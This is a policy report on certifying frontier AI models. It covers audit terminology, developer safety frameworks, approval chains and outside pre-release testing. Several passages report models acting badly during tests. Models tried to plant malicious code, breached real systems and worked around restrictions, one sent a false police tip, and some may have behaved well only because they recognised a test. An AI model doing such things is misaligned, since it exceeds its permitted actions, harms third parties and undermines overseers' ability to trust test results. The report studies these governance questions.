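# Who May Certify an AI Model: Internal Evaluation Teams and Independent Auditors

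## What it means to certify an AI model

Certifying a product means formally stating, on the authority of a recognised body, that it meets a standard. The most powerful AI models reach the market without the kind of certificate that aircraft and many medical devices have, though prominent people in the industry have begun to ask for this to change. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, the chair of Google DeepMind, called in October 2026 for a certification process that would adapt as the technology changes.

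An AI model is the trained program at the core of a product such as a chatbot or a coding assistant. This report concerns models from frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that train general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the cutoff at systems no more than a year behind the best. A model that writes good software may also help a criminal attack a computer network, and a model that knows biology may help someone make a weapon. Some models have also done harmful things that nobody asked for. So before a release, someone has to find out how dangerous the new model is, and someone has to decide whether to release it. People loosely call all of this "certifying" the model, but this section divides it into four acts because different people can perform each one.

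### Four acts under one word

Certifying a model starts with evaluation, which is any activity that measures what the model, or the organisation behind it, does. For example, a tester might give the model a simulated company network and find that it breaks in on seven attempts out of ten. That finding is not enough to determine whether seven in ten is too many.

Verification is narrower and means checking whether a specific claim is true. The claim may be about how much computing power went into training, an example Brundage and colleagues give, or about whether a filter against questions about weapons was running during the tests, as the developer stated. The checker finds the claim true, finds it false, or cannot tell.

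A safety determination is a judgement about whether a model's risks are acceptable under stated criteria. It needs a line between tolerable and intolerable risk, which no test supplies. Martino Lena (2026) observes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that developers take positions on what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that nobody requires them to disclose these positions as decisions.

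Two competent parties can therefore judge the same evidence differently. Brinsa describes a case from October 2026. In a test that July by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had tried to push malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI and Anthropic both replayed the episode. Anthropic found that its newer models started the attack between 0 and 13 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for Mythos 5. Neither party disputed these percentages, but the two disagreed about how reassuring the figures were. Anthropic doubted that the newer models were behaving well only because they recognised a test. AISI thought the question was still open, since those models talk about being tested far more often.

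The last act is the release decision, which differs from the others because it carries the power to permit or refuse deployment. Whoever holds that power may release a model that the safety staff think is too dangerous, or hold back one that everyone thinks is safe but that costs too much to run. A safety determination binds the release decision only where a law, contract or company rule requires it.

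### Audits, certificates and who issues them

Standards bodies worked out much of this vocabulary before frontier AI existed. The reference text is *Conformity assessment* (2020) from ISO and IEC, two organisations that write many of the world's technical standards. It describes four steps in order: testing to determine some characteristic of the thing being assessed, a review of whether the tests were adequate, a decision on whether the thing meets the requirements, and an attestation, which is the statement that it does. "Decision" here means a conclusion about evidence, not permission to sell. According to the standard, even an attestation "does not, of itself, provide contractual or other legal guarantees".

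In an audit, a qualified party systematically examines evidence to assess an organisation's claims and practices against stated criteria. An audit can include evaluations and verifications. ISO/IEC require the criteria to exist beforehand so that the auditor knows which information to collect. An outsider who tests a model and only afterwards considers what would have been good enough has done an evaluation, which may be very useful, but not an audit. Audits also differ in depth, so Brundage and colleagues propose grading them by assurance level.

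Certification is a third party's attestation that a product meets the requirements. When the organisation that provides the product makes the same attestation, it is called a declaration. A first-party assessment comes from that organisation, and it remains first-party if an outside consultant does the work under the organisation's control. A second-party assessment comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a customer; ISO/IEC also include regulators who act on behalf of consumers. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the product.

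The developer of a new AI model usually publishes a system card with it, a report that describes the model's tests and safeguards. If the developer writes there that the model is safe to release, it has declared the model safe, but it cannot certify its own model, however good its tests were.

Accreditation formally recognizes that an auditor or certifier is competent and impartial, so it applies to the examiner, not the model. ISO/IEC distinguish impartiality, which is objectivity about the outcome, from independence, which is freedom from another's control. A testing firm that no developer owns, but that earns most of its income from one developer, is independent in this sense but may find it harder to be impartial.

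The ISO/IEC standard also distinguishes verification from validation. Verification applies to claims about events that have already happened or results already obtained, and the assessor confirms that the claim is true. Validation applies to claims about a future use, and the assessor confirms only that the claim is plausible for that use. An assessor could therefore verify the claim "The model refused 98 per cent of dangerous requests in our test", but could only validate "The model is safe to release", because that is a prediction about what will happen once millions of people have the model.

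### One model, from training to release

Imagine a developer that finishes training a model in March and hopes to sell it in May. Its internal evaluation team starts work first, with access that nobody else has: the model's weights (the numbers that hold what it has learned), the training records, and versions without safeguards. The team measures what the model can do in areas such as hacking and biology. A second internal team may check the first one's work. Such a team is among the arrangements in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that the leaders of six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.)

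In April the developer lends the model to an outside evaluator, which may be a private research group or a government institute. In the United States, the government institute is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May 2026 to test their models before release. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* notes that developers may hand over versions with reduced safeguards or none for tests that bear on national security. Brundage and colleagues credit the American and British institutes with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before release. But the institutes only measure and advise. techUK (2024), a trade association, summarised the approach the British institute set out that year, saying that the institute is not a regulator and that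 developers decide whether to release their models.

An auditor, if the company hires one, has a different job from the evaluator. The auditor could check whether the team tested the version the company plans to release, whether anyone softened an unfavourable result, and whether staff followed the company's safety framework. This framework is the company's published policy on which risks it tests for, at what thresholds it acts, and who decides.

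Somebody has to make the safety determination by May. In the imagined company, the head of safety writes a recommendation and a few executives compare the results with the thresholds in the framework. Real developers have their own procedures. An auditor or regulator could also make the judgement, given criteria and a mandate. After the determination, the chief executive approves the launch, unless the board of directors has kept that power.

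The accord barely addresses what it means to certify a model. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems found. On that description, no layer is responsible for declaring a model safe or approving its release.

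A regulator may act at several points. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures, as Martino Lena notes. One person may also perform several acts at once. An executive who sets the threshold, reads the results and picks the launch date makes the safety determination and the release decision together, and afterwards nobody may be able to tell the two apart.

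### What a certificate would cover

A certificate always applies to a particular object, and ISO/IEC's list of possible objects includes products, processes, systems, claims, persons and organisations. Four of these matter for AI, and a reader who mistakes one for another will draw the wrong conclusion from the certificate.

A certificate for a model would cover the trained program as it behaved under specified tests. But people use deployed systems, which combine a model with other software, permissions and safeguards. Brinsa compares an assistant that drafts an email for a person to review with an agent that may send the email, open attachments and carry out instructions on connected systems. Both can use the same model. He would therefore tie approval to a documented combination of model, permitted actions and protective controls, and reexamine the evidence when that combination changes.

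The argument is sound within its limits, but following it would multiply the work, since one general-purpose model may go into thousands of products. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if the underlying model has been audited separately. The two positions are compatible, and together they imply at least two layers of assessment.

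Certification of deployed systems already exists on a modest scale. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes AIUC-1, a certification for AI agents that involves technical testing, repeated every quarter. The American accountants' body AICPA now offers it jointly with SOC 2, an established examination of a company's controls over the data it handles. (Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells assessments of this sort.)

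An assessor can also examine the management process, as in SOC 2, by checking whether a company has suitable procedures and follows them. Such a finding is limited, because a developer could follow its procedures exactly and still release a dangerous model if the thresholds in them were badly chosen.

The broadest thing an auditor can certify is the whole company. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to work at this level to avoid what they call abstraction errors, in which an assessor examines one part and draws conclusions about the whole. A thief may steal a model that passed all its tests. A model used only inside the company can also do damage, and a review of public products would miss it. However, a customer learns rather little about any one model from a favourable finding about the company.

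Desai warns that, whatever is being certified, customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the entire system. Developers also keep adjusting their models and the software around them, so an accurate conclusion can become misleading, within days or weeks by Brundage and colleagues' estimate. The remedies, in ISO/IEC's terms, are surveillance, which is repeated assessment to keep a certificate valid, and suspension or withdrawal when it no longer holds.

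### Information on one side, independence on the other

Who may certify an AI model matters because the people who know most about it also have a great deal to gain from its release. Frontier developers compete on capability, speed and market position while also judging whether their own products are too risky to sell. Brundage and colleagues call this a structural conflict of interest, and report that safety teams come under pressure to narrow their work or sign off early so a launch can go ahead. Even without bad faith, a close-knit team can talk itself out of its doubts.

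Outsiders have less to gain than internal teams, but they also see less. Most of them work from public information and public products. Those with more access get it under private contracts, and the developer can influence when they test, what they test and what they publish. The developer can also refuse them access. Brinsa cites a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 without giving AISI access beforehand, the first time the institute had missed one of the company's frontier releases. Anthropic has not explained why.

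The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) makes a stronger complaint, that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on evaluations by the companies or by vendors they select. "Entirely" is an overstatement because government institutes also evaluate models, although they too test models before release by agreement with the companies.

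Publishing everything would not solve the problem, because some details would help people get around a model's safeguards and most readers could not interpret the rest. This is the main reason Brundage and colleagues argue for auditors, who would see confidential material and publish conclusions that others could rely on. But independence does not improve an assessor's evaluations. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) grants that outsiders could reduce conflicts of interest and bring wider expertise, but describes effective assessment as an unsolved problem, since it is notoriously hard to build evaluations that measure what the assessor intends.

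### Whether anyone certifies frontier models now

As of early December 2026, no body certifies frontier models as safe. The British institute, AISI, said early on that certification was not its role. Its results gave a snapshot of what a model could do and did not formally designate any system "safe" or "unsafe", according to Computer Weekly's 2024 article *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*. In an early discussion of outside testing, AISI explained that the science was "too nascent" for evaluations to serve as certification. The American centre, now called CAISSI by its parent agency, NIST, tests models and gives feedback. The accord brings in outside auditors, but Desai points out that it does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what independence requires.

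The closest thing to a certifying body is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found by early 2027. It would operate without government oversight and be modeled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, relays reports that it would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. In ISO/IEC's terms, certifying auditors is accreditation, and the models themselves would still go on sale without a certificate.

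## How developers test and approve their own models

In practice, the developer of a frontier model tests it and approves it for sale. The developer's safety framework sets out how it intends to do this. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023.

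Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised their frameworks since then. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has been in force since 8 July, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the public summary that the European Union's code of practice calls for.

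All three frameworks deal only with the worst outcomes. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model that gives bad medical advice or defames somebody can still pass the whole procedure. The companies have other policies for these smaller harms.

### From a threat model to a release

Developers begin with a threat model, which describes who could cause a disaster with the model's help, what stops them today, and which step the model would make easier. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria: there is a plausible route to the harm, testers can measure the ability behind it, the harm would be severe, people could not have done the same with the tools of 2021, and the damage would be immediate or irreversible. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that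 improves itself, but dropped persuasion in 2025. Google DeepMind still has a threshold for "harmful manipulation", though it describes the threshold as exploratory. A company can therefore determine part of the outcome when it chooses which dangers to look for.

Next, OpenAI runs automated capability tests on every model the framework covers. Each test has a preset score that counts as a warning. If the results leave doubt, specialists investigate further, for instance with studies in a biology laboratory. The tests for biological weapons cover five stages of making one, and check both what the model knows and whether it can use tools such as online ordering.

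Testers try to draw out the most a model can do, a process they call elicitation. They use a version that almost never refuses, at its most powerful settings, with the best supporting software. OpenAI still treats one round of tests as a lower bound on the model's abilities, because users may later find ways to get more out of it. Google DeepMind adds a margin by setting "alert thresholds", which a model should trigger if it might reach the dangerous level before the next full assessment.

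Comparing test results with a threshold takes judgment, because thresholds are described in words. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry, for example, if it can give a novice with basic training meaningful help in creating a known threat, and no test score is equivalent to that. OpenAI relies on "holistic judgment" here, and Google DeepMind expects its assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis". Anthropic (2026) reported in February that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its thresholds for automating AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold.

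OpenAI's Astra went through these steps in the summer of 2026. OpenAI rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity, its top level, if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. On 7 August, after several days of test results and expert assessments, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. OpenAI applied the threshold cautiously, counting the doubt against the model.

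Once a model crosses a threshold, someone has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's staff write down each way harm could occur, the safeguard meant to prevent it, the evidence that the safeguard works, and the risk that remains. The evidence may come from red-teamers, who try to break the safeguards, or from records of how often users have got around them. OpenAI considers malicious users separately from a model that misbehaves on its own, because filtering users' questions does little to stop the model's own misbehavior. At Google DeepMind, a model that reaches one of the higher thresholds also needs a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable.

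Developers then report their findings. OpenAI's staff write a report on capabilities and another on safeguards for the company's internal advisers, and the company publishes a system card, which may also quote outside tests. Anthropic also publishes a system card with each new model, but puts its overall judgement of risk in a separate Risk Report every three to six months. If it releases a significantly more capable model between Risk Reports, it publishes an analysis of that model alone. Developers can also update a system card after the model's release. OpenAI (2026) added a note to Astra's card on 22 September because it had updated some of the alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A week later, it added an appendix on always-on agents, called dots, that run on the same model.

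The last steps are a recommendation and a decision. OpenAI's advisers can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence on the safeguards, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose stronger ones or a narrower release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced Astra's release on 3 September, 27 days after the August warning, and confirmed that the model was Critical. The company had strengthened its protections against harmful cyber activity. Before the launch, OpenAI had said that only a group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work at first.

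The case also exposed a gap in the framework. In 2025, OpenAI committed to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards, and it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. The rewrite was still in progress when Astra appeared to reach it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model improves by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It kept its largest planned run on hold and let other Astra work resume in stages as each part met new security rules. Whether OpenAI kept its 2025 commitment depends on whether those rules, written in August, count as adequate safeguards for a Critical model, and the framework leaves that decision to OpenAI.

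### Who recommends, who decides and who can overrule

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind divide these jobs differently, and some are more open about it than others. The table shows what each company commits to in its current framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests | Internal experts, with outside parties as appropriate | Internal teams, with outside experts in some cases | Internal teams, with outside experts as needed |
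| Who recommends | The experts who draft the Risk Report; colleagues comment on it | Safety Advisory Group | No one named |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive or a delegate | "The appropriate governance function" |
| Who can overrule | Board and Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve in one special case | Board | No one named |
| What the board sees | The decision, the Risk Report and internal feedback, after approval | The process, and any reports it asks for | Not stated |
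| Internal use | Risk Reports cover the riskier internal models | Covers major new agents; Critical models need safeguards during development | Reviews high-risk use, for some risks only |

At Anthropic, a staff member called the Responsible Scaling Officer is in charge of carrying out the Responsible Scaling Policy. This officer and the chief executive decide, in the same step, whether the risk assessment is adequate and what the company will deploy or develop. They then send the decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that can appoint directors. The board can replace the chief executive, but the policy gives it no veto over an ordinary Risk Report.

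Anthropic makes an exception when a major part of its case for going ahead is that its model adds little danger because competitors' models are already about as dangerous. The board and the trust must then both approve the Risk Report. OpenAI may lower its safeguards when a rival releases a comparable model without them, but it has to acknowledge this publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and find that the overall risk does not meaningfully increase. Google DeepMind lists rivals' models among the things it may weigh when it judges the risk of misuse, and requires no extra approval. All three companies can therefore find a model acceptable partly because of the danger posed by rivals' models, but only Anthropic's framework takes that decision away from executives.

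OpenAI separates advice from decision more clearly. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders from different departments, reviews the reports and makes a recommendation, which the chief executive or a delegate accepts or rejects. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", because the leadership may decide without it. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision, but it does not have to approve a launch beforehand. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) notes that when the attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure, the company also accepted that its directors must consider only its mission of benefiting humanity on matters of safety and security. On paper, this gives OpenAI's board the strongest position of the three.

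Google DeepMind does not say who approves its models. The governance section of its Frontier Safety Framework is one paragraph, which mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with "escalation procedures". A commentary, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, is favourable overall about the new version but calls this section thin, and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability. The criticism is fair. Google may well have a careful process, but outsiders cannot hold it to that process without knowing who is responsible for it.

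Companies can also change these rules. In its first policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported one executive's explanation that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic adds that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay in some circumstances, for example if it has a clear lead in highly capable models and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The argument about competition is serious, but the company that made the promise also decided when it no longer applied, and it needed no outside consent to do so.

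### Three lines of defence

Banks and other large companies often organise this kind of work into "three lines of defence", a model that the Institute of Internal Auditors has long promoted. The first line is the operating teams, which must manage the risks they take in their work. The second is a separate risk function, which sets limits and challenges what the operating teams do. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are working. Internal auditors are employees, but they report to the board so that executives cannot suppress findings about their own departments.

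Frontier developers only partly match the three-lines model. At OpenAI, the teams that build and launch models are the first line, and the Safety Advisory Group acts as the second. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, gives the members one-year terms, and decides what to do with their advice, so the members are advising the people who will decide whether to reappoint them. For the third line, OpenAI provides for independent audits of its security controls and promises to investigate reported violations, but its framework mentions no internal auditor who checks whether the capability tests and the group's reviews took place as described.

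Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer works in all three lines at once. The officer approves deployments, oversees how the company carries out the policy, interprets the policy where it is unclear, and receives reports of violations. An employee who thinks a release violated the policy may therefore be complaining to the person who approved it. To guard against this, Anthropic lets staff choose another recipient, including an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, a board member must be among the recipients. The board also receives a quarterly update on such reports. Anthropic promises regular internal reviews of how it implements the policy but does not specify who conducts them or whether the reviewers report to the board. It also hires an outside party about once a year to check that it followed its procedures.

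At both companies, the people who evaluate a model and the people who approve it answer to the same chief executive, as employees do at any company. This matters more because the chief executive is also responsible for revenue and launch dates. Companies usually address this problem by having internal audit report directly to the board. The White House accord's internal checking team and board committee would create a similar arrangement.

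Anthropic also lets many employees see the evidence, as another check. At least 200 receive the full Risk Report, and the rest of the regular staff get a version with minimal redactions. Until July 2026 all regular staff were entitled to the full text, but Anthropic narrowed the group because some of the material had become too sensitive. At OpenAI, employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the advisory group's recommendation. Employees who have read the evidence can object to a decision, but nobody has to act on the objection.

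### Models in use before their release

Most of these steps lead up to a release, but a review at that point comes too late to prevent harm that a model does earlier. In 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others. Anthropic then found that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations, Axios reports.

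The frameworks cover internal use unevenly. Google DeepMind reviews "high-risk" internal deployments for the risk that a model will act against its developers' intentions or accelerate AI research beyond what people can manage. It doesn't require this review for misuse, such as an employee using a model for hacking, because it considers background checks and access restrictions sufficient. Anthropic's Risk Reports include internal models that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, and always include any that the company uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. But if the company starts using such a model between reports, it examines that decision in the next report. Anthropic may take up to 30 days to publish an analysis of the model after determining that the risks are significantly greater.

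OpenAI's framework covers important new agents even if only employees use them, and in principle it requires safeguards for a Critical model from the training stage onwards. But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) admits that before the Hugging Face incident the company did not monitor all the training runs and other work in which models used tools, concentrating instead on the runs it thought most dangerous. Since August it has required monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates its stronger models with tools.

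OpenAI went further in September, when its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The paper treats full safety cases as a distant aim because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* was describing separate protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. If OpenAI writes this into its framework, it will have to approve a model several times, starting well before there is a product to sell.

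### What insiders can do that outsiders cannot

One good reason to have a developer's own staff do much of this work is their access to the model. OpenAI's new monitoring system reads a model's internal activity at every token (the word or piece of a word produced at each step). It passes anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, it pages three teams, which must pause the work if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The whole process uses about 20 per cent as much computing power as the monitored models. An outside evaluator with only a user account could not do this monitoring.

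Internal teams are also fast. OpenAI got its worrying results on Astra over a few days, without first having to negotiate access as an outsider would have. It reached its conclusion on the evening of 6 August, published it the next day, and then required monitoring whenever anyone used Astra with tools.

Some of the relevant knowledge exists only inside the company. To judge whether AI is speeding up AI research, Google DeepMind can run tests and also look at how fast its own researchers are progressing. It reasons that outsiders will probably try no harder than Google to use its models to speed up AI research, so its own experience is a fair guide to what the models can do.

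The strongest reason for internal testing is that insiders can test a model while it is still in training. Google DeepMind assesses intermediate versions, and OpenAI can pick one for a full assessment if it expects severe risks before release. If a team finds a problem during training, it can change the training, but a week before launch it can mostly just add filters or argue for a delay. Insiders can also rerun an episode in which something went wrong. Anthropic reran one incident after editing the record to make it clearer to Claude Mythos 5 that it was not in a simulation. The model acknowledged that real harm was more likely but still attacked.

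A company can give outside auditors the access its own team has, and auditors can hire experts. They would find it harder to match an internal team's speed and daily presence during training. These two advantages justify having insiders run the tests, but they do not by themselves justify letting the company decide alone what the results mean.

### Pressure, missed incidents and dissent

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported several lapses. One round of evaluations had finished three days late. Some tests had left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, so they may have understated what the model could do. Anthropic thought they were unlikely to have understated it by much, and judged that none of the lapses had made its models meaningfully less safe.

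Anthropic said that testing every three months had forced its teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones, so it extended the interval to six months, or sooner if the effective computing power behind its models had grown fourfold. This gave the testers more time, but it also let a model improve for longer between tests. OpenAI faced the same pressure from faster releases, and in 2025 it turned to automated tests that could keep up, along with periodic deeper studies. Neither company's account mentions an executive ordering anyone to cut a test short. Both companies adapted their testing to the pace of model development, and neither proposed slowing that pace.

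Incidents during testing raise a more basic doubt about whether developers know what their models are doing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the company's smaller models, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. The tip was marked as spam. Anthropic took two months to detect and report the incident, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...* (2026).

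Anthropic described the impact of these actions as minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Its earlier assessment of the cybersecurity incidents was similar in tone. The company conceded that the models' actions were misaligned, but pointed out that the models had kept to the exercises they were given, had sometimes tried to stop, and had never hidden what they did. It thought such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use.

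That may all be true, and a false tip is far less serious than the catastrophes that Anthropic's policy addresses, but the delay is harder to dismiss. An internal evaluation team's great advantage is that it can see everything, yet for two months nobody noticed, or at least nobody reported, that a test had reached a police department. OpenAI's target of 30 minutes suggests what a developer now considers reasonable, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI meets that target.

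*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. The framework does not help settle this, because it assigns duties to the advisory group and the leadership but does not require the company to keep a testing team of any particular size or independence.

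Some of the people closest to the process have lost confidence in it. According to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns...* (2026), David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October 2026 and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. The pauses in August support that reply, but they had not changed Robinson's mind. One resignation proves little about any particular model, but Robinson's is significant because he oversaw how safety test results were reported to the public.

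On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many current employees of the two companies also no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. The word "many" does not come from a survey, and outsiders cannot tell how many of these employees have seen the test results themselves. The report does show that the evaluators' position has become hard to reconcile with a normal launch schedule, but it does not show that the approval process has failed, since the companies have not released the models in question.

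OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back. Staff at the companies have also been debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, though Anthropic warned that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe.

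## How outside evaluators test a model before release

Outside evaluators do not answer to the executive who sets the launch date, but if a developer keeps a model's weights private, they cannot test the model before release unless the developer gives them access.

### Who the evaluators are

AISI, the British institute, tests models for dangerous skills such as hacking, for unprompted misbehaviour, and for weak safeguards. It does this by agreement with developers. AISI described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025 as voluntary, deepened a partnership with Google DeepMind that December, and announced another with Microsoft in May 2026. As a government body, it can also consult the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's cyber defence agency, when designing tests.

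Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has sometimes worked with it. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3's hacking ability. CAISI now has its own agreements with several developers, and the US government has a separate voluntary framework for early access to leading models.

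Private evaluators tend to specialise. METR has built sets of tasks that test whether a model can do AI research by itself. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model hides its aims from the people who oversee it. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, lists both as examples. SecureBio, a nonprofit, studies catastrophic biological risks, and Irregular, a security company, measures how well models can hack.

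### The terms of a test

A test begins with an invitation or a standing agreement. The developer and the evaluator agree on which dangers the evaluator will examine, what it will receive and for how long, and what it must keep secret. The Frontier Model Forum expects evaluators to show that they can protect sensitive material before they receive any. Evaluators must also contain the model. After the incident with Claude Mythos 5 in July 2026, AISI tightened the security of its evaluations, and on 1 October it reported that it had more work to do.

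The developer then provides a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model saved during training. An evaluator who tests an early checkpoint may describe a model that nobody will use. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo tested a near-final version, while SecureBio received a pre-release version, a "helpful-only" version that does not refuse dangerous requests, and two configurations with safeguards.

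Evaluators test a model without its safeguards to measure how much harm it could do if somebody stole it or found a way round them, and with its safeguards to measure how well they work. SecureBio tested Astra both ways. With safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9 per cent of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also allowed 95.3 per cent of the harmless requests, down from 99 per cent for Sol.

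Evaluators can have different levels of access to a model. With black-box access, they see only what the model writes and does. Grey-box access adds some inside information, and white-box access includes everything, even the weights. Four private firms that tried to break Astra's safeguards had grey-box access through a connection that showed which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. This let them probe weak points far more systematically than a customer could. Many of OpenAI's own attackers could also read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers share only the minimum an evaluator needs and protect their weights and training data, so white-box access will be rare if developers follow that advice.

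Time and computing power also limit the test. AISI found that raising the usual caps on an AI agent's computing use changes how capable the agent appears. An evaluator with a small budget or only a few days may therefore underestimate a model.

Before publication, the developer usually sees a draft so that it can correct mistakes and point out trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. The contract determines whether the developer may only comment, which leaves the evaluator in control of the text, or has the right to approve it. The findings often appear first as a summary in the developer's system card, and some evaluators also publish their own account. According to the system card for GPT-6 Astra, the model solved 86 of 226 challenges in one of Irregular's hacking tests, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* breaks the result down by difficulty. The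 success rate rose from 14 per cent for Sol to 63 per cent for Astra on easy challenges, and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any at the top level, called Elite.

### Three functions of outside testing

The Frontier Model Forum assigns three functions to outside assessment, which it calls confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

Confirmation means checking the developer's own work. The evaluator may rerun the developer's tests, usually those with surprising results or results close to a threshold. It may also check whether a test measures the right thing, since a model could do well on questions about pathogens merely because it knows a lot of general microbiology. Or it may review the developer's safety case, which is closer to auditing. Repeating a test properly requires a nearly identical model and full records of the original test, including the exact prompts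 and scoring rules. The Forum admits these are often hard to get.

Astra's virology score depends on how refusals are counted. SecureBio wrote 322 questions about laboratory problems, and OpenAI ran them itself. Astra got 55.8 per cent right, or 63.1 per cent if refusals count as correct, as OpenAI assumes when it wants a cautious upper estimate. SecureBio's own run of its virology test gave 57.8 per cent, excluding the questions that Astra refused. All three scores are far above the 31 per cent that OpenAI uses as its warning level, so the outside test confirmed the internal one.

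Robustness means testing the same claim by another method. METR and Apollo mostly do this, using tests they designed themselves, and so do red-teamers. If two teams use the same flawed test, they will make the same mistake. Agreement between two different methods is therefore better evidence than getting the same result by repeating one test, although disagreement is harder to interpret.

Supplementation means providing expertise the developer lacks. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, helped OpenAI write 60 questions about practical knowledge that people gain only in a laboratory. This is useful, but in ISO/IEC's terms it is first-party work, not independent assessment. When a company announces that outside experts took part in its testing, it matters whether they checked the company's conclusions or helped produce them.

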